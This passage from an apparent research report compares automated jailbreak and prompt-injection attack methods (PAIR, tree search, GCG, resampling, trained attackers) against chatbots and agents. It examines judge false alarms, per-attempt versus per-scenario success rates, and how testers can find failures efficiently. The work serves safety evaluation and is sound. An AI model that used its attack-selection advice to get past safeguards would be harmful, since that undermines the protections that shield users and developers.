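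In Franco's tests, which search looked stronger depended on the judge. On Opus 4.8, the panel of five models rechecked the successes flagged by the search judge, and at least four had to agree to confirm one. The panel confirmed 54% of the flagged successes for tree search but only 15.5% for PAIR. These shares imply that the search judge alone would have given PAIR a success rate of about 49% and tree search about 16%. After the recheck, the rates were 7.7% for PAIR and 8.5% for tree search. PAIR covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories, but that can't explain so large a reversal.

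Even the confirmed success rates depend on the voting rule. A June 2026 version of the study counted a success when two of three judges agreed, and reported a rate of 11.5% for tree search on Opus 4.8 instead of 8.5%.

Beyer and colleagues checked whether the judge's false alarms could explain the benefit of sampling many replies. Two people graded 400 replies that the judge had flagged as harmful. They confirmed 59% of those from the original attacks, which draw one reply, and 54% of those from runs in which only one of many replies was flagged. Correcting for false alarms lowered the success rate of GCG with 50 replies on Llama 3.1 8B only from 65% to 62%, because most successful runs contained several flagged replies.

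The corrected figures need some caution. The single-reply rate for the same attack fell from 32% to 25%, which implies that about 78% of flagged replies were real. If only 59% were real, as stated, the rate would have fallen to 19%. The figures for 1,000 unchanged requests are uncorrected and especially prone to false alarms.

Search has some advantages that false alarms don't explain. In OpenAI's comparison of sequential and independent attempts, an attack succeeded if the target broke a rule, such as never revealing a PIN. A program can check for such violations without a judge's opinion, and using feedback still helped.

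### Easy and robust targets

Resending the same request is hardest to beat when the target fails often. On Llama 3.1 8B, sending a request 1,000 times achieved nearly the same success rate as GCG with 50 replies, using about one twenty-third of the computation. In Chouldechova and colleagues' test on Llama 2 7B, sending it 50 times came close to the best of 17 attacks. But on the deeply aligned version of Llama 2 7B, 1,000 repeats reached a success rate of only 9%, compared with 37% for GCG. Optimisation was worth the extra computation there because replies to the original request were almost never harmful.

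Two other comparisons suggest the same. GPT-5 was the most robust target in *MT-JailBench* and the only one on which X-Teaming kept its lead with ten interactions. That lead was about 11 behaviours out of 159, which could be chance. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. They progressed at a similar pace on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

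On the best-defended chatbots, Franco's results seem to favour search even more strongly, but the search also had more tries. Tree search succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5, about twelve times the rate for one-shot persuasion. Persuasion had one try per request, while the search ran for three rounds and tried several prompts in each. Against Opus 4.8, persuasion succeeded on 3.0% of requests and the search on 8.5%. Ten independent tries at persuasion's rate would succeed on up to 26%. The true figure for ten tries would be lower because some requests are much harder than others, but without that figure we can't tell how much the tree contributed.

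The results also count both empty responses and harmless answers as failed attacks. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that did get a response, tree search succeeded about equally often on Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%), so Fable 5's advantage against tree search came mostly from its empty responses. Persuasion still succeeded less often on Fable 5 (0.7%) than on Opus 4.8 (3.1%).

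Developers' own reports on current models show that fixed and adaptive tests can give different results. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a fixed set that people had written for a 2025 prompt-injection contest. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, it succeeded in some attempts, but fewer than 4%. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often.

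OpenAI reports that in its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-6 Astra system card also describes the model as much more robust over longer interactions, based on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing. A refusal rate on a set of tests doesn't show what an attacker trained on the model could do. SEMA-Auto, the attacker described earlier that reads the chatbot's replies, succeeded on 38% of HarmBench requests after training against GPT-6 Astra, although HarmBench covers many subjects besides cyber misuse.

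Anthropic has also published prompt injection results by number of attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from a system card released on February 5, 2026, for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. If all scenarios had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at 17.8% each would have broken practically every one, so here too the failures were concentrated in some scenarios.

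Newer models resist attacks better, but how safe they are depends on whether the reported success rate is per attempt or per scenario. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites the Fable 5 system card for adaptive attacks on coding agents, which had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts could break up to 56% of scenarios. If it is the rate per scenario, the model is far safer.

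### One failure, many failures or a rate

A tester who needs only one failure to show that a safeguard can break should start with the method that uses the fewest resources. Against a weak target, that is probably resampling with small changes to the message. If a few hundred tries produce no failure, a trained attacker or a search guided by the replies becomes more attractive.

The attacker with the most successes may not be the best choice for finding many different failures. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) compared searches for attacks on an AI agent that uses tools. One highly optimised search ran for 180 seconds and found five real attacks, all of the same type. Three simple 60-second searches together found three real attacks of two types, while a single simple search of 180 seconds found none. These numbers are so small that another run could easily change the order, but the aggressive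 bandit showed the same lack of variety as the optimised search.

Training can be designed to reduce this problem. In OpenAI's early experiments, attackers trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When an attacker was trained against nine models, the attacks it found for one often failed on the others, which suggests it had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

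The measure of success should also reflect variety, so that a search gains little by finding the same weakness repeatedly. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) fixes the number of queries and counts distinct confirmed failures per unit of time. It also reports how many of six threat categories the search reached, how often failures could be reproduced and how much they differed from known attacks.

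Random sampling is better than search for estimating how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, whatever the budget. A search sends more of the messages that cause failures, so its success rate depends on both the search and the chatbot. Suppose 5% of the bookshop's customers ask about characters, and the chatbot spoils the ending in 20% of those conversations and in no others. The failure rate in ordinary use is then 1%. An attacker that has learned to ask about characters in 80% of its conversations will get spoilers in 16% of them.

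The tester can correct for this by weighting each conversation by how common its kind is in real use, divided by how often the attacker chose that kind. Here each conversation about characters gets a weight of 0.05/0.8, which turns 16% back into 1%. The tester needs to know both frequencies, and the attacker must sometimes choose every kind of conversation that real users have. A bandit with random exploration can meet the second condition, but a beam search that drops low-scoring conversations can't, because it produces no data on how they would have continued.
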